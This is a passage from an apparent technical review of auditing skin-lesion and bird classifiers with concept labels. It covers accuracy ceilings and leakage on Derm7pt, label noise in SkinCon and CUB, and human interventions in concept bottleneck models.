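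The figure also depends on how researchers code the labels and which cases they include. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) reduces the eight vessel labels to "absent" and "present" and simplifies several other criteria. Merging labels can combine profiles but can't split them, so the ceiling for that coding is at most 92.1% and may well be lower. *CFCML* (2026) keeps only the 827 melanomas and nevi. Removing images can't add to the 80 unavoidable errors, so the ceiling there is between 747/827 (90.3%) and 100%.

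### What a score above the ceiling means

Nápoles and colleagues conclude that any concept bottleneck model scoring above 92.1% on the full dataset must be using leaked information. For example, a "soft" bottleneck can leak information because it passes on a score between 0 and 1 for each concept. Two lesions may both count as having irregular streaks, but with scores of 0.6 and 0.9. If melanomas tend to get higher scores, the model can use the difference to separate lesions that have the same labels. A "hard" bottleneck removes that difference by rounding each score to a definite label before computing the answer.

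A hard bottleneck can still exceed the ceiling, because the proof applies to classifiers that receive the recorded labels, whereas a bottleneck model diagnoses from the labels it predicts. Nápoles and colleagues show a melanoma and a seborrhoeic keratosis that have the same recorded profile, with hairpin-shaped blood vessels as the only feature present. They think the vessels in the melanoma look more like linear irregular ones. A model that predicted "linear irregular" for the melanoma and "hairpin" for the keratosis could diagnose both correctly from those labels.

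As with the bone spurs in the knee X-rays, such predictions could count as leakage even if they were better labels. A score above 92.1% on all 1,011 images therefore shows that the model used something beyond the recorded labels. To find out what, the auditor has to look at the images where the model's concepts differ from the recorded ones, preferably with a dermatologist who doesn't know the diagnoses.

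Most published scores do not cover all 1,011 images. *Graph-Based Intercategory and Intermodality Network for Multilabel Classification and Melanoma Diagnosis* (2021) reports that the official test set has 395 lesions. The ceiling for that set depends on which of the conflicting images it contains, and Nápoles and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling varies between splits. An auditor who uses the ceiling as a warning sign should recompute it for the images on which the model was scored.

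A score below the ceiling does not rule out leakage. *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* (2024) lists concept-based models with accuracies between about 76% and 88% on Derm7pt. Any of these models could be making mistakes on easy profiles and using leaked information to offset some of those errors.

### Inconsistent labels or a coarse checklist

Two lesions can have the same profile but different diagnoses because someone labelled the checklist criteria for one of them wrongly or by a different standard, or because the checklist has no criterion for what distinguishes them. A wrong diagnosis can also create this conflict.

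Nápoles and colleagues blame variation between observers, ambiguous lesions and the subjectivity of dermoscopy. Their most concrete evidence for faulty labels is the pair of lesions with hairpin vessels. Both lesions are labelled as having no pigmentation, but Nápoles and colleagues see localised, regular pigmentation in the keratosis and diffuse, irregular pigmentation in the melanoma. If they are right, correct labels would separate the two lesions. However, the researchers work in information systems and engineering departments, and they say that dermatologists would have to confirm their reading. This is also only one pair, and they knew both diagnoses when they looked at it.

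They also calculate each mixed profile's conflict ratio, the share of its images with the less common diagnosis. They treat ratios below 0.2 as probable labelling noise and higher ones as a sign of genuine uncertainty. The average ratio is 0.31, and nine profiles reach the maximum of 0.5.

This inference is weak because most profiles are small. In a profile with two images, one wrong label is enough to produce the maximum ratio of 0.5, and four of the five examples the paper lists at that maximum have only two images. One image with a different diagnosis from the rest gives a ratio of 0.33 in a profile of three and 0.25 in a profile of four. The ratio can fall below 0.2 only in a profile of at least six. So a high ratio may just mean the profile is rare.

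Conflicts are to be expected even with perfect labels. The checklist is meant to pick out lesions that need a closer look, which is less demanding than diagnosing them, and it flagged a quarter of the atypical nevi in its developers' test. Nápoles and colleagues note that irregular globules together with a veil or irregular streaks can occur in both melanomas and pigmented Spitz nevi, which are benign. In Derm7pt, 73% of the lesions with irregular dots or globules and a veil are melanomas, so the combination is a strong warning but far from proof. The developers tested the checklist only on melanomas and nevi, and it was never meant to tell a melanoma from a seborrhoeic keratosis, the two diagnoses in the pair with hairpin vessels.

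*DermKG* (Huang, Li and Lin, 2026) reports a similar result for another dataset, 3,230 skin images that dermatologists had labelled with 48 descriptive terms. The images covered 113 diseases but had only 813 distinct descriptions, and 11% of the images shared the same description, a red plaque. The highest possible accuracy in naming the disease from these descriptions was 38.9%. Labelling errors may have contributed, but more careful labelling would not change the fact that many skin diseases look like red plaques.

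The ceiling is a poor measure of label quality, because inconsistent labelling can raise it as well as lower it. If one rater calls a network typical and another calls a similar one atypical, two lesions that belong in the same profile end up in different ones, and a difference in their diagnoses no longer counts as a conflict. If someone assigned all seven labels at random, with each possible label equally likely, the labels would mean nothing. Yet the expected number of pairs with the same profile but different diagnoses would be 252 × 759 / 8,640, or about 22, and the ceiling would be around 98%, higher than with the real labels.

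Several dermatologists could settle much of the question by relabelling the 306 images without knowing the diagnoses. If they consistently gave different labels to the melanomas and the other lesions in a mixed profile, the original labels were wrong. If they consistently gave both the same labels, the checklist is too coarse. If they disagreed with each other, as experts did on most of these features in the studies of dermoscopic agreement, neither the original labels nor the new ones would be a firm basis for an audit. Nápoles and colleagues chose to delete images instead. They call relabelling the most solid remedy but consider it costly and warn that it could introduce new disagreements.

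### Deleting the conflicting images

Their main filter removes all 306 images with a mixed profile, leaving a subset of 705 called Derm7pt+. They argue that a bottleneck model should not learn from contradictory examples, and that the removed cases are impossible for a concept-only model, not merely difficult.

A model that outputs probabilities can still learn from lesions that have the same profile but different diagnoses. If two are melanomas and two are benign, it can learn that the chance of melanoma is about 50%, which is useful for a doctor to know. The deleted lesions may also still be possible for a doctor or an ordinary image classifier to diagnose, since both use more information than the seven labels.

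The filter removes 136 of the 252 melanomas (54%) but only 170 of the 759 other lesions (22%). These are the melanomas that share a profile with a lesion that isn't a melanoma, so they probably include many that doctors and models could mistake for something else. The filter also removes more than half of the images with irregular dots or globules, and nearly half of those with irregular streaks or a blue-white veil, so an auditor studying how a model handles these concepts loses much of her evidence.

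Suppose a model misses 10% of the melanomas with an unambiguous profile and 40% of those with a mixed one. It would miss about 66 of 252 melanomas (26%) on the full dataset, but only about 12 of 116 (10%) on Derm7pt+. An audit on the clean subset would therefore make the model look far safer.

The subset also can't be used to check whether the seven criteria are enough to identify melanoma, because the researchers deleted all the counterexamples, leaving only one diagnosis for each profile.

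Their alternative, the asymmetric filter, removes only the 170 non-melanoma lesions from the mixed profiles and keeps every melanoma. They recommend it for screening, where a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm. It lets an auditor count missed melanomas, but it hides false alarms because the deleted lesions are the ones whose labels match those of a melanoma. A model that called all of them cancerous would score no worse.

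Nápoles and colleagues give the ceiling for this subset as 83.2% and describe the subset as partly inconsistent. Both claims appear to be mistaken. The 83.2% equals 841/1,011, the share of images that the filter keeps. Once the filter removes the other lesions, the 50 mixed profiles contain only melanomas, so no conflicts remain and the ceiling by their formula is 100%.

They trained hard bottleneck models with 19 image networks on each subset. The table shows the best results. Concept accuracy is the average share of concept labels that the model predicted correctly. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, averaged here over the two diagnoses.

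| | Full dataset | All conflicting images removed | Conflicting melanomas kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,011 | 705 | 841 |
| Melanomas | 252 | 116 | 252 |
| Accuracy ceiling | 92.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answering "not melanoma" | 75.1% | 83.5% | 70.0% |
| Best model: accuracy | – | 90% | 85% |
| Best model: F1 | – | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Best model: concept accuracy | – | 70% | 70% |

Melanomas are rarer in the smaller subset, so a model can score well there by hardly ever diagnosing one. The 90% on that subset is therefore not directly comparable with the 85% on the larger one. The best model beats a baseline of always answering "not melanoma" by about 6 points on the smaller subset and 15 on the larger one. The weakest network on the smaller subset scored 74%, below the baseline. These comparisons are approximate because the models' scores come only from the test portion of each subset.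 The results omit the share of melanomas that each model missed, which is the figure an auditor would need most.

Even the best models got about 30% of the concept labels wrong. Nápoles and colleagues take this as a sign that noisy labels, not the choice of network, limit the bottleneck's performance. They may be right, but small training sets and rare labels could also contribute; only two lesions in the whole dataset have wreath-like vessels. The errors also undo part of the cleaning, because two lesions with different recorded profiles can still get the same predicted profile.

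The experiments do not show whether deleting the images helps. Nápoles and colleagues recommend training on consistent data and then letting the model deal with ambiguous cases in practice. But they also filtered the test images and did not train a comparison model on the full dataset. A direct test would train one model on the filtered training images and another on all the training images, then score both on the complete test set.

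*Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* describes a more cautious way to clean test data. An algorithm flagged suspicious images in six skin datasets, and several dermatologists checked them. The researchers then removed irrelevant images and near duplicates but only estimated what percentage of labels were wrong. An auditor using Derm7pt could likewise keep all 1,011 lesions and report the model's errors separately for the 705 with an unambiguous profile and the 306 with a mixed one.

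## Finding a skin classifier's errors with dermatologists' descriptive terms

The seven criteria in Derm7pt are designed only for spotting melanoma. Auditing a classifier that sorts all kinds of skin lesions into benign and malignant requires a broader vocabulary. Dermatologists already have one, because they learn to describe lesions to each other by shape, texture and colour. *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) turned this clinical language into a list of concepts and used it to examine one classifier's mistakes.

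### One dermatologist's labels for 48 terms

Two dermatologists, with five and six years of clinical experience, wrote the list of terms before they reviewed the images. They consulted a standard textbook and picked terms for the most common shapes, textures and colours, and both had to approve every term. The list has 48 terms, such as "plaque" (a broad raised area), "ulcer" and "purple". The images are ordinary photographs, not dermoscopic ones. Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection scraped from two online atlases, is the source of 3,230 images, which Huang and colleagues also used to show how many diseases share a description. Another 656 come from Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a Stanford collection in which biopsies confirmed every diagnosis.

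A single dermatologist with six years of experience labelled the images, although the abstract says "dermatologists" did. The team considered detailed definitions unnecessary because dermatologists learn the terms in training. The dermoscopy experts in the earlier study had no definitions either, and they agreed poorly on many features.

Other dermatologists checked some of the labels in two ways. In the first, a dermatologist saw the terms already marked on 323 images and accepted 1,056 of the 1,082 terms (97.6%). This method can catch terms the labeller marked wrongly, but not terms the labeller overlooked. It also makes agreement more likely, since a reviewer may accept a borderline label she would not have chosen herself.

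In the second check, two dermatologists with 12 and 5 years of experience independently labelled 956 images. They agreed with the original labels 92% of the time on the atlas images and 94% on DDI. Daneshjou and colleagues give no chance-corrected figure and no figures for individual concepts. They also don't define agreement, and the percentages depend heavily on how it is defined.

Suppose that it counts every yes/no decision, 48 per image. By the published counts, the atlas images have about 3.1 terms each, or 6.5% of the 48. A validator who marked nothing at all would then agree with the original labels on 93.5% of decisions, which is more than the reported 92%. If both dermatologists marked 6.5% of the boxes and disagreed on 8% of them, they would have marked the same box only 2.5% of the time. Each would have confirmed about four in ten of the other's positive labels. Pooled over all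 terms, Fleiss' kappa would be

(0.92 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878) = 0.34,

while AC1 would be 0.91. If agreement instead means the share of marked terms that the second dermatologist also marked, 92% is excellent. An auditor would need the raw labels from both dermatologists to find out which it is.

### Debugging DeepDerm

The classifier was DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known 2017 model that labels a lesion as benign or malignant. Its training images overlap with Fitzpatrick 17k, so Daneshjou and colleagues tested it only on DDI. It did badly, with an AUC of 0.595. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen malignant lesion higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

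To explain the mistakes, they used the 22 terms that had at least 50 atlas images. For each term, they derived a concept activation vector from 50 images with the concept and 50 without it, which gave them v₁ to v₂₂. They then took the activations e of a DDI image that DeepDerm had misclassified and searched for weights w for which

e + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₂₂v₂₂

would get the opposite answer. The search penalised large weights. A positive weight for "ulcer" means that shifting the activations towards "ulcer" would help to correct the mistake, and a negative weight means that shifting them away would help.

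In one example, DeepDerm classified a malignant lesion as benign. The terms with large positive weights were "telangiectasia" (small, permanently widened blood vessels), "ulcer" and "friable" (tissue that looks as if it would bleed easily). All three are known signs of skin cancer. Daneshjou and colleagues concluded that DeepDerm would have been more likely to classify the lesion correctly if the lesion had shown these signs. They ran the method on a batch of mistakes but published only examples, so their results do not show which concepts accompany errors most often.

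The example is better evidence of what DeepDerm responds to than of why it failed. Any classifier that has learned that ulcers suggest cancer will move towards "malignant" when someone adds an ulcer, whatever caused its error in this case. A more direct test would compare how often DeepDerm misses cancers with and without ulcers. But only 13 DDI images have the label "ulcer", and only 5 have "telangiectasia". With 5 images, a single image can change the error rate by 20 percentage points.

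In a second experiment, they converted DeepDerm into a concept bottleneck model. The new model scores each image along the 22 vectors, and a linear layer computes the diagnosis from those scores. They trained this layer on 2,787 atlas images that had diagnoses but no concept labels. The new model's AUC on DDI was 0.639, slightly higher than DeepDerm's. The table gives their published weights and the number of images with each label. A positive weight counts towards malignancy.

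| Concept | Weight | Atlas images | DDI images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulcer | 1.19 | 154 | 13 |
| Telangiectasia | 1.02 | 100 | 5 |
| Black | 0.75 | 90 | 29 |
| Purple | 0.49 | 85 | 2 |
| Friable | 0.31 | 153 | 14 |
| Dome-shaped | −0.13 | 146 | 67 |
| Scar | −0.71 | 123 | 4 |
| Pustule | −0.84 | 103 | 0 |
| Patch (a flat area of changed colour) | −0.96 | 149 | 6 |

These weights come from the converted model, whose last layer was trained on different images than DeepDerm's, so DeepDerm may weight the concepts differently. Daneshjou and colleagues also warn about "scar", which counts as a sign of a benign lesion in the converted model. Skin cancers can return next to the scar from an earlier operation, and some rare ones look like scars, but the dataset probably contains few of either.

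### Findings that would survive labelling errors

Some of the results do not depend on the concept labels. DeepDerm's AUC on DDI was 0.649 for the lightest skin and 0.528 for the darkest, and calculating these values requires only diagnoses and skin tones. Random labeling errors would probably have only a limited effect on the results that do use the concept labels.

Let μ₁ be the average activations of images that really contain a concept and μ₀ the average for those that don't. If a share a of the "present" labels and a share b of the "absent" labels are wrong at random, the difference between the two labelled groups becomes

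(1 − a − b)(μ₁ − μ₀).

If 15% of the "present" labels and 5% of the "absent" labels are wrong, the difference between the group averages shrinks to 80% of its length but points in the same direction. This is only a rough guide, because the linear classifiers that produce the vectors do more than compare averages and 50 images per group is a small sample. Still, the finding that broken skin pushes the model towards "malignant" would probably hold despite a moderate number of labelling errors.

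A dermatologist with an unusual threshold is a bigger problem, because her errors are all in the same direction. An erosion is a loss of the skin's surface layer, and an ulcer goes deeper. If the labeller tended to call deep erosions ulcers, the "ulcer" vector would partly represent erosions, and more images from the same labeller would not help. The claim that the model responds to ulcers in particular therefore depends on one person's judgement. The same is true of "patch", the strongest sign of a benign lesion. A patch is a flat discoloration more than 1 cm across, and a smaller one is a macule. Daneshjou and colleagues acknowledge that judging size from a photograph is subjective. Only 13 atlas images are labelled "macule", too few for the audit, so the audit can't show whether size matters or whether any flat discoloration would have the same effect.

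### Two dermatologists without a fixed list

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues also audited DeepDerm, along with four other classifiers, two of which were phone apps. They reported the audit in a preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, which later appeared as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). For each classifier, they trained image generators to alter a photograph in ways that changed the classifier's answer, producing a "benign" and a "malignant" version. Two dermatologists independently compared the versions without knowing which was which, and described in their own words any differences they noticed.

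For all five classifiers, the most frequent difference was darker pigmentation in the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. But the two dermatologists noticed many changes outside the lesion, including hair, brown spots on the surrounding skin and a pink tint across the whole image. SkinCon's terms describe lesions, and none covers hair or the tint of a photograph. An auditor using only those terms would have had to record the tint as "erythema" (redness of the skin) or leave it out.

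The tint was also the one finding that DeGrave and colleagues could test directly. They used software to shift the colours of 20,260 dermoscopic images and ran the classifiers again. When the images were pinker, DeepDerm predicted benign more often and Scanoma, one of the phone apps, predicted malignant more often, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. This result holds whether or not a third dermatologist would have noticed the tint. There was no reliable way to add or remove most of the other attributes, such as an atypical pigment network, without changing anything else, so those findings depend more on what two dermatologists saw and how they described it.

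The researchers also asked each dermatologist which version looked more like a melanoma and calculated kappa between their answers and the classifier's. This measures how closely the classifier's judgement matches a dermatologist's, but not whether two dermatologists would describe the same difference in the same way.

Free description can also miss features that affect a classifier's predictions. How often an attribute appears in the results depends partly on how easily people notice it, and DeGrave and colleagues point out that a subtle change can have a large effect on a prediction. A classifier may also use patterns that dermatologists have no words for. This audit is not fully independent of SkinCon, because two dermatologists, Cai and Daneshjou, are authors of both.

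### A different list for South Indian clinics

Madarkar, Madarkar and colleagues (2025) labelled 5,450 photographs from about 3,000 outpatients in South India for *DermaCon-IN*. They modelled their work on SkinCon and consulted dermatologists about which terms suited local practice. Forty of their 47 descriptive terms match SkinCon's, and the seven new ones include pitted nails, discoloured nails and stretch marks.

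The Indian list's developers dropped "friable", "dome-shaped" and "translucent" because they found that these had no distinct appearance in a flat photograph. "Black" and "purple" are also missing, so four of the nine concepts in the table of weights have no direct counterpart in the list. One of the four, "friable", was part of the explanation for DeepDerm's mistake, so an auditor using the Indian list could not have reported that explanation in the same form, even with the same classifier and images.

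Much of the difference probably comes from the patients. About 41% of the Indian images show infections and 1% show tumours, while tumours make up 93% of DDI. Colours such as black matter more to someone looking for melanoma than to someone treating ringworm. Each list may suit its own clinic, but an audit that uses only one will miss some problems the other could reveal.

Four dermatologists, with 1 to 11 years of experience, divided the Indian images among themselves, and a second dermatologist reviewed 10–15% of each batch. Madarkar and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa (the two-rater version) of 0.84. That is high, but the annotations also included diagnoses and body parts. Dermatologists will agree that a rash is on a foot more readily than that the skin feels hardened, so a single kappa is weak evidence of agreement on any one descriptive term. If the reviewers could see the first set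 of labels, as in SkinCon's first check, that would also have raised agreement.

### Rare terms and automatic labels

A term on the list can play no part in the audit. When Daneshjou and colleagues examined DeepDerm, they left out 26 of SkinCon's 48 terms because each had fewer than 50 atlas images. One of these was "blue", which has only five. Blue areas can be a sign of melanoma, but this audit could not have shown whether DeepDerm overlooks them. Madarkar and colleagues kept some rare terms, such as "gray". But when they trained concept bottleneck models on their labels, the best model predicted only 21 of the 47 descriptive terms as present in any disease category.

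Kim, Gadgil and colleagues (2024), in *MONET (Medical cONcept rETriever)*, offer a way to label concepts without asking a dermatologist about every image. *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models* describes MONET as a model trained on 105,550 pairs of images and text from medical articles and textbooks. It learned to match skin images with descriptions, so an auditor can type in a term such as "blue" and get a score for how well each image fits it, without first collecting 50 examples.

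An auditor would still need labelled examples to check whether MONET's scores are right. Kim and colleagues report that board-certified dermatologists verified MONET's annotations and that it performs competitively with models trained on existing concept labels. The dermatologists looked at the images with the highest scores, which are likely to be the clearest cases. For a numerical test, the researchers used SkinCon's labels as the reference standard and left out terms with fewer than 30 examples, so the test does not cover the rarest terms. It also counts any disagreement between MONET and SkinCon's one labeller as MONET's mistake.

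### Redness on darker skin

Madarkar and colleagues describe erythema as often subtle in pigmented skin and associate the colour "salmon" especially with lighter skin. These clinical observations don't measure how often raters disagree, but they suggest how the same label could mean different things on different skin. If a dermatologist overlooks faint redness on dark skin, the "no erythema" group will contain inflamed lesions from dark-skinned patients. A classifier that does badly on inflamed dark skin would then seem to do badly on lesions that aren't red.

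SkinCon's published figures are not enough to tell whether this happened. Very dark or black skin appears in about 32% of the DDI images and 13% of the atlas images, yet agreement was slightly higher on DDI. This may be because the DDI images have fewer terms each, which raises raw agreement if it counts every yes/no decision. The labeller marked erythema in 36% of DDI images and 58% of atlas images, but DDI consists mostly of tumours, so the difference could be due to disease rather than skin tone. To check, several dermatologists could label erythema independently and report their agreement for each skin tone, preferably within the same disease.

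### Explanations that are stable but wrong

A model's explanation in terms of concepts can be unreliable even if the concepts are well chosen. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) tests such explanations by altering the image. The study used 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four datasets, and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Two kinds of model scored the concepts: MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about an image in words.

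The researchers divided each photograph into a few regions, blacked out different combinations of them and recorded how the concept scores changed. From this they estimated which regions each score depended on. They then added a date stamp or a hospital logo, neither of which has any medical meaning, and repeated the analysis. They measured stability as the overlap between the original explanation A and the new explanation B:

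|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

that is, the number of elements in both explanations divided by the number in either. A value of 1 means that the explanation did not change.

To measure correctness, they compared the important regions with reference labels of the concept's location. In two of the datasets, the vision-language model's explanations for lesions had a stability of 0.98 and 1.00 when a date stamp was added, but the AUC for picking out the right regions was only 0.51 to 0.54, about what choosing regions at random would give. The paper's accuracy figures for this model on the other two datasets are best left aside because many of them match figures in its table for a different measure to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

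MedSAM's explanations for blood vessels had the opposite problem. They mostly picked out the right regions in the original photographs, but adding an irrelevant mark changed them considerably. In one dataset, their AUC was 0.76 or 0.91, depending on how the researchers weighted the altered images. Stability was only 0.66 with the date stamp and 0.43 with the logo.

Mollapour and colleagues did not have clinicians validate the explanations, and their sample is too small to rank the two models. A stability test compares a model only with itself, so it needs no expert labels but cannot detect an error that the model makes consistently. If SkinCon's labeller regularly called erosions ulcers, a model trained on those labels could mislabel an erosion as an ulcer both with and without the date stamp.

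## Bird attributes: experiments with unreliable concept labels

The studies of skin images show how much concept labels vary, but not how much wrong labels harm a model trained on them. To measure that, researchers have to introduce errors into the labels on purpose, retrain the model and compare the results. They have done this mostly with photographs of birds.

The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset, or CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowd workers described the birds with 312 yes/no concepts in 28 groups, such as wing colour and beak shape, and marked how sure they were. The dataset also gives the position of 15 body parts in each photograph, so researchers can check both whether a model predicts a concept correctly and whether the prediction depends on the right part of the bird. CUB became the standard benchmark for bottleneck models after Koh and colleagues tested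 theirs on it and on knee X-rays.

### One label per photograph or one per species

Each label came from one worker who was not a bird expert. Koh and colleagues considered these labels too noisy to use directly and replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If workers had marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow got the label "black wings". They then kept only the 112 concepts present in at least ten species. Later studies mostly use these species-level labels, although the original labels for each photograph are still available.

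The workers looked at different birds, whereas raters in an ordinary majority vote look at the same case. The vote therefore removes real differences between the birds as well as mistakes. If most photographs of a species show the red males, the brown females also get the label "red". *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that the vote improves performance but could make a model less fair in some cases.

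In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the two label sets agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Some of that agreement is expected by chance, because most concepts are absent from most birds. Keeping only the labels that workers were definitely sure of removed about 45% of the pairs and raised agreement only to 84%, so workers' hesitancy is not the main reason for the mismatch.

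A worker's label for a photograph may conflict with the species label because part of the bird is hidden, because the vote erased variation within the species, or because the worker made a mistake. In nearly two-thirds of the conflicts, the worker marked a concept as present but the species label was "absent". Hidden parts do not explain these conflicts, so the cause must be the vote or a mistake. Workers probably made quite a few mistakes. Bottleneck models trained on the per-photograph labels matched the species labels 84% of the time but matched other per-photograph labels only 80% of the time, most likely because the models had averaged out some of the workers' errors.

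### Flipping labels at random

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, followed Koh's set-up and treated its concept labels as correct. They flipped each training label with a fixed probability, regardless of the photograph or the concept. Without any flips, their model named the right species in 74.3% of test photographs. Species accuracy fell to 57.7% with 10% of the concept labels flipped, and to 4.0% with 40% flipped. Random guessing among the 200 species would give 0.5%. Concept accuracy fell much less, from 96.5% to 85.4%.

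That smaller fall is misleading. The model predicts 112 concepts for each bird, so an accuracy of 96.5% means about 4 errors per bird and 85.4% means about 16. Some species differ in only a few concepts, so 16 errors can easily make one look like another. By Koh's count, "absent" labels outnumber "present" ones by about nine to one on average, so a model that marked every concept as absent could reach up to 90% accuracy.

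When a concept is rare, random flips also make the share of wrong "present" labels much higher than the share of labels flipped. If a concept is present in 100 of 1,000 photographs and 10% of the labels are flipped, 90 of the 100 correct "present" labels stay, but 90 of the 900 "absent" labels also become "present". Half of the "present" labels are then wrong. With 40% flipped, 60 "present" labels are right and 360 are wrong.

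The damage also depends on how the model's two parts, g (photograph to concepts) and f (concepts to species), are trained. In their main experiments, Park and colleagues trained the two independently, so f learned from the flipped labels. In sequential training, f learns from g's predictions instead. In joint training, g and f learn together, and g's concept scores can shift to improve f's species predictions. The table shows species accuracy followed by concept accuracy.

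| Labels flipped | Independent | Sequential | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.7% / 93.8% | 66.6% / 93.8% | 75.2% / 85.9% |
| 20% | 50.3% / 91.6% | 59.3% / 91.6% | 69.2% / 78.4% |
| 30% | 23.3% / 89.1% | 47.0% / 89.1% | 59.8% / 67.6% |
| 40% | 4.0% / 85.4% | 6.1% / 85.4% | 50.1% / 57.3% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the joint model still named half of the birds correctly, although its concept predictions were not much better than chance. Much of the species information in its concept scores must have been leakage. Someone who looked only at species accuracy would pick the joint model as the most robust, but its concept scores are the least useful for an audit.

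Flipping the species labels instead of the concept labels did little harm. Park and colleagues attribute this to f being a simple linear formula with little capacity to memorise wrong answers. Missing concept labels also seem less harmful than wrong ones. In *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026), hiding 90% of the available concept labels in one dataset left task accuracy essentially unchanged and lowered concept accuracy by only 1.8 points. Corrupted labels did more damage overall because they contradict the correct ones. If this holds for experts, a dermatologist who can't tell whether a streak is present would do better to leave the label blank than to guess.

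Label errors reduced accuracy less on AwA2, a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animals with 85 concepts. Flipping 30% of the labels lowered accuracy by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 51 on CUB. The independently trained model's accuracy didn't drop sharply until 40% of the labels were flipped, when it fell from 86.5% to 41.9%. The joint model's accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 81.7%. One possible explanation is that AwA2 has about 750 photographs per kind of animal and CUB has about 60 per species, so a model has more chances to average out the errors. Another is that the animals in AwA2 tend to look less alike than similar birds, such as two sparrows. The experiments don't separate these explanations. SkinCon's atlas has about 29 photographs per disease, which is much closer to CUB than to AwA2.

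### The concepts that suffer most

Every concept's labels had the same chance of being flipped, but accuracy fell much more for some concepts than for others. Park and colleagues call a concept "susceptible" if its accuracy fell by more than the average, and about 23% of the concepts were. With 40% of the labels flipped, the model was right about susceptible concepts 39.6% of the time and about the others 98.6% of the time. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the prediction were all susceptible.

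Park and colleagues suspect that these concepts are more ambiguous. But an accuracy below 50% means that the model was wrong more often than right, and ambiguity alone would not obviously cause that. With 40% of the labels flipped, a species with black wings is labeled as having them in about 60% of its photographs, and a species without them in about 40%. That difference gives the model little to learn from, so it may have fallen back on "absent" for concepts that were really present. The other concepts would then stay accurate mainly because they really were absent.

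An auditor who reports only average concept accuracy could miss a failure like this. If a skin model were right about 98% of absent features but missed most of the streaks and veils that were present, its average would still be high.

### Correcting the concepts afterwards

Park and colleagues also simulated interventions by replacing predicted concepts with the original, unflipped labels. When they replaced all of them, a model trained on clean labels reached 99.8% species accuracy. Models trained with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels flipped reached 98.4%, 95.7%, 89.4% and 53.1%. Even with every concept corrected, the last model was less accurate than the clean model was without interventions (74.3%), because its f had also learned from flipped labels and often predicted the wrong species from correct concepts.

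The high figures make interventions in general look more effective than they are. Since every photograph of a species has the same labels, replacing all 112 concepts effectively tells the model the species. A birdwatcher who filled in only what she could see would give the model less information and would also make mistakes. When Park and colleagues entered some wrong corrections, the model trained on clean labels lost little accuracy, but the models trained on flipped labels lost considerably more.

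They propose one remedy for training and one for use. The training remedy is sharpness-aware minimisation. Ordinary training looks for model weights w that give a low error L(w). This method looks for weights whose error stays low even after the worst possible small change ε:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ],

where ρ limits the size of the change. Models trained this way tend to be less sensitive to wrong labels. On CUB, the method raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2% with 20% of the labels flipped, and from 4.0% to 5.0% with 40% flipped. It also helped only slightly with some other designs of concept-based model.

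The second remedy is to correct the concepts the model is least certain about, those with scores nearest to 0.5. Among susceptible concepts, the more uncertain ones tended to be more damaged. With 20% of the labels flipped, correcting the ten most uncertain concepts raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0%, while correcting ten random concepts raised it to only 62.1%. Adding sharpness-aware training to the uncertainty-based corrections brought accuracy to 85.1%. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy reached only 12.4% even with both remedies.

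### Corrections from people who are unsure

In these simulations, the person correcting the model always knows the right answer. Collins, Raman and colleagues had already studied what happens when the person doesn't, in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023). They worked mainly with concept embedding models, a variant of the bottleneck model that represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score but still lets a person correct the probability that the concept is present.

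The first experiments simulated uncertainty, using chest X-rays and sums of handwritten digits. Models trained on definite yes/no labels gained much less from corrections when the corrections were uncertain. Training on soft labels, which record a probability instead of yes or no, helped the models cope, but labels that were too soft made the models worse.

CUB's own certainty marks were difficult to use. A worker could mark a whole group of concepts as "probably", but nobody knows whether that meant 60% or 90%, and the choice of number sometimes changed the results dramatically. The marks also don't show which concepts in the group the worker doubted. Someone describing a beak might hesitate between "dagger" and "pointed" while being certain that it isn't rounded. Spreading the doubt over all the beak shapes made the corrections less useful.

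Collins and colleagues therefore collected new labels, called CUB-S. They recruited 89 people through a crowdsourcing site, and each person described two photographs using all 28 groups of concepts. For each group, participants picked the options they found plausible and dragged bars to show how likely each one was. This gave 4,984 soft labels in total. About half of the photographs were ones the models usually got wrong.

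Most participants' probabilities were reasonably accurate, but a few participants' were very inaccurate. On average, participants gave too little probability to unlikely options and too much to likely ones, and they often chose exactly 0 or 100. However, the study measured accuracy against the average of the original CUB labels for the bird's species. A participant who could not see a bird's tail and sensibly divided her probability between several shapes would therefore seem inaccurate. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent error comes from detail that the original labels lack.

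The models handled these real soft labels poorly. Some corrections changed a wrong species prediction to the right one, but others did the reverse. Training on soft labels derived from CUB's certainty marks reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. When an auditor tests a model with interventions, a drop in accuracy after a doctor enters "70% sure of a veil" could mean that the doctor was wrong or that the model never learned to use a 70% label.

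### What the concept scores respond to

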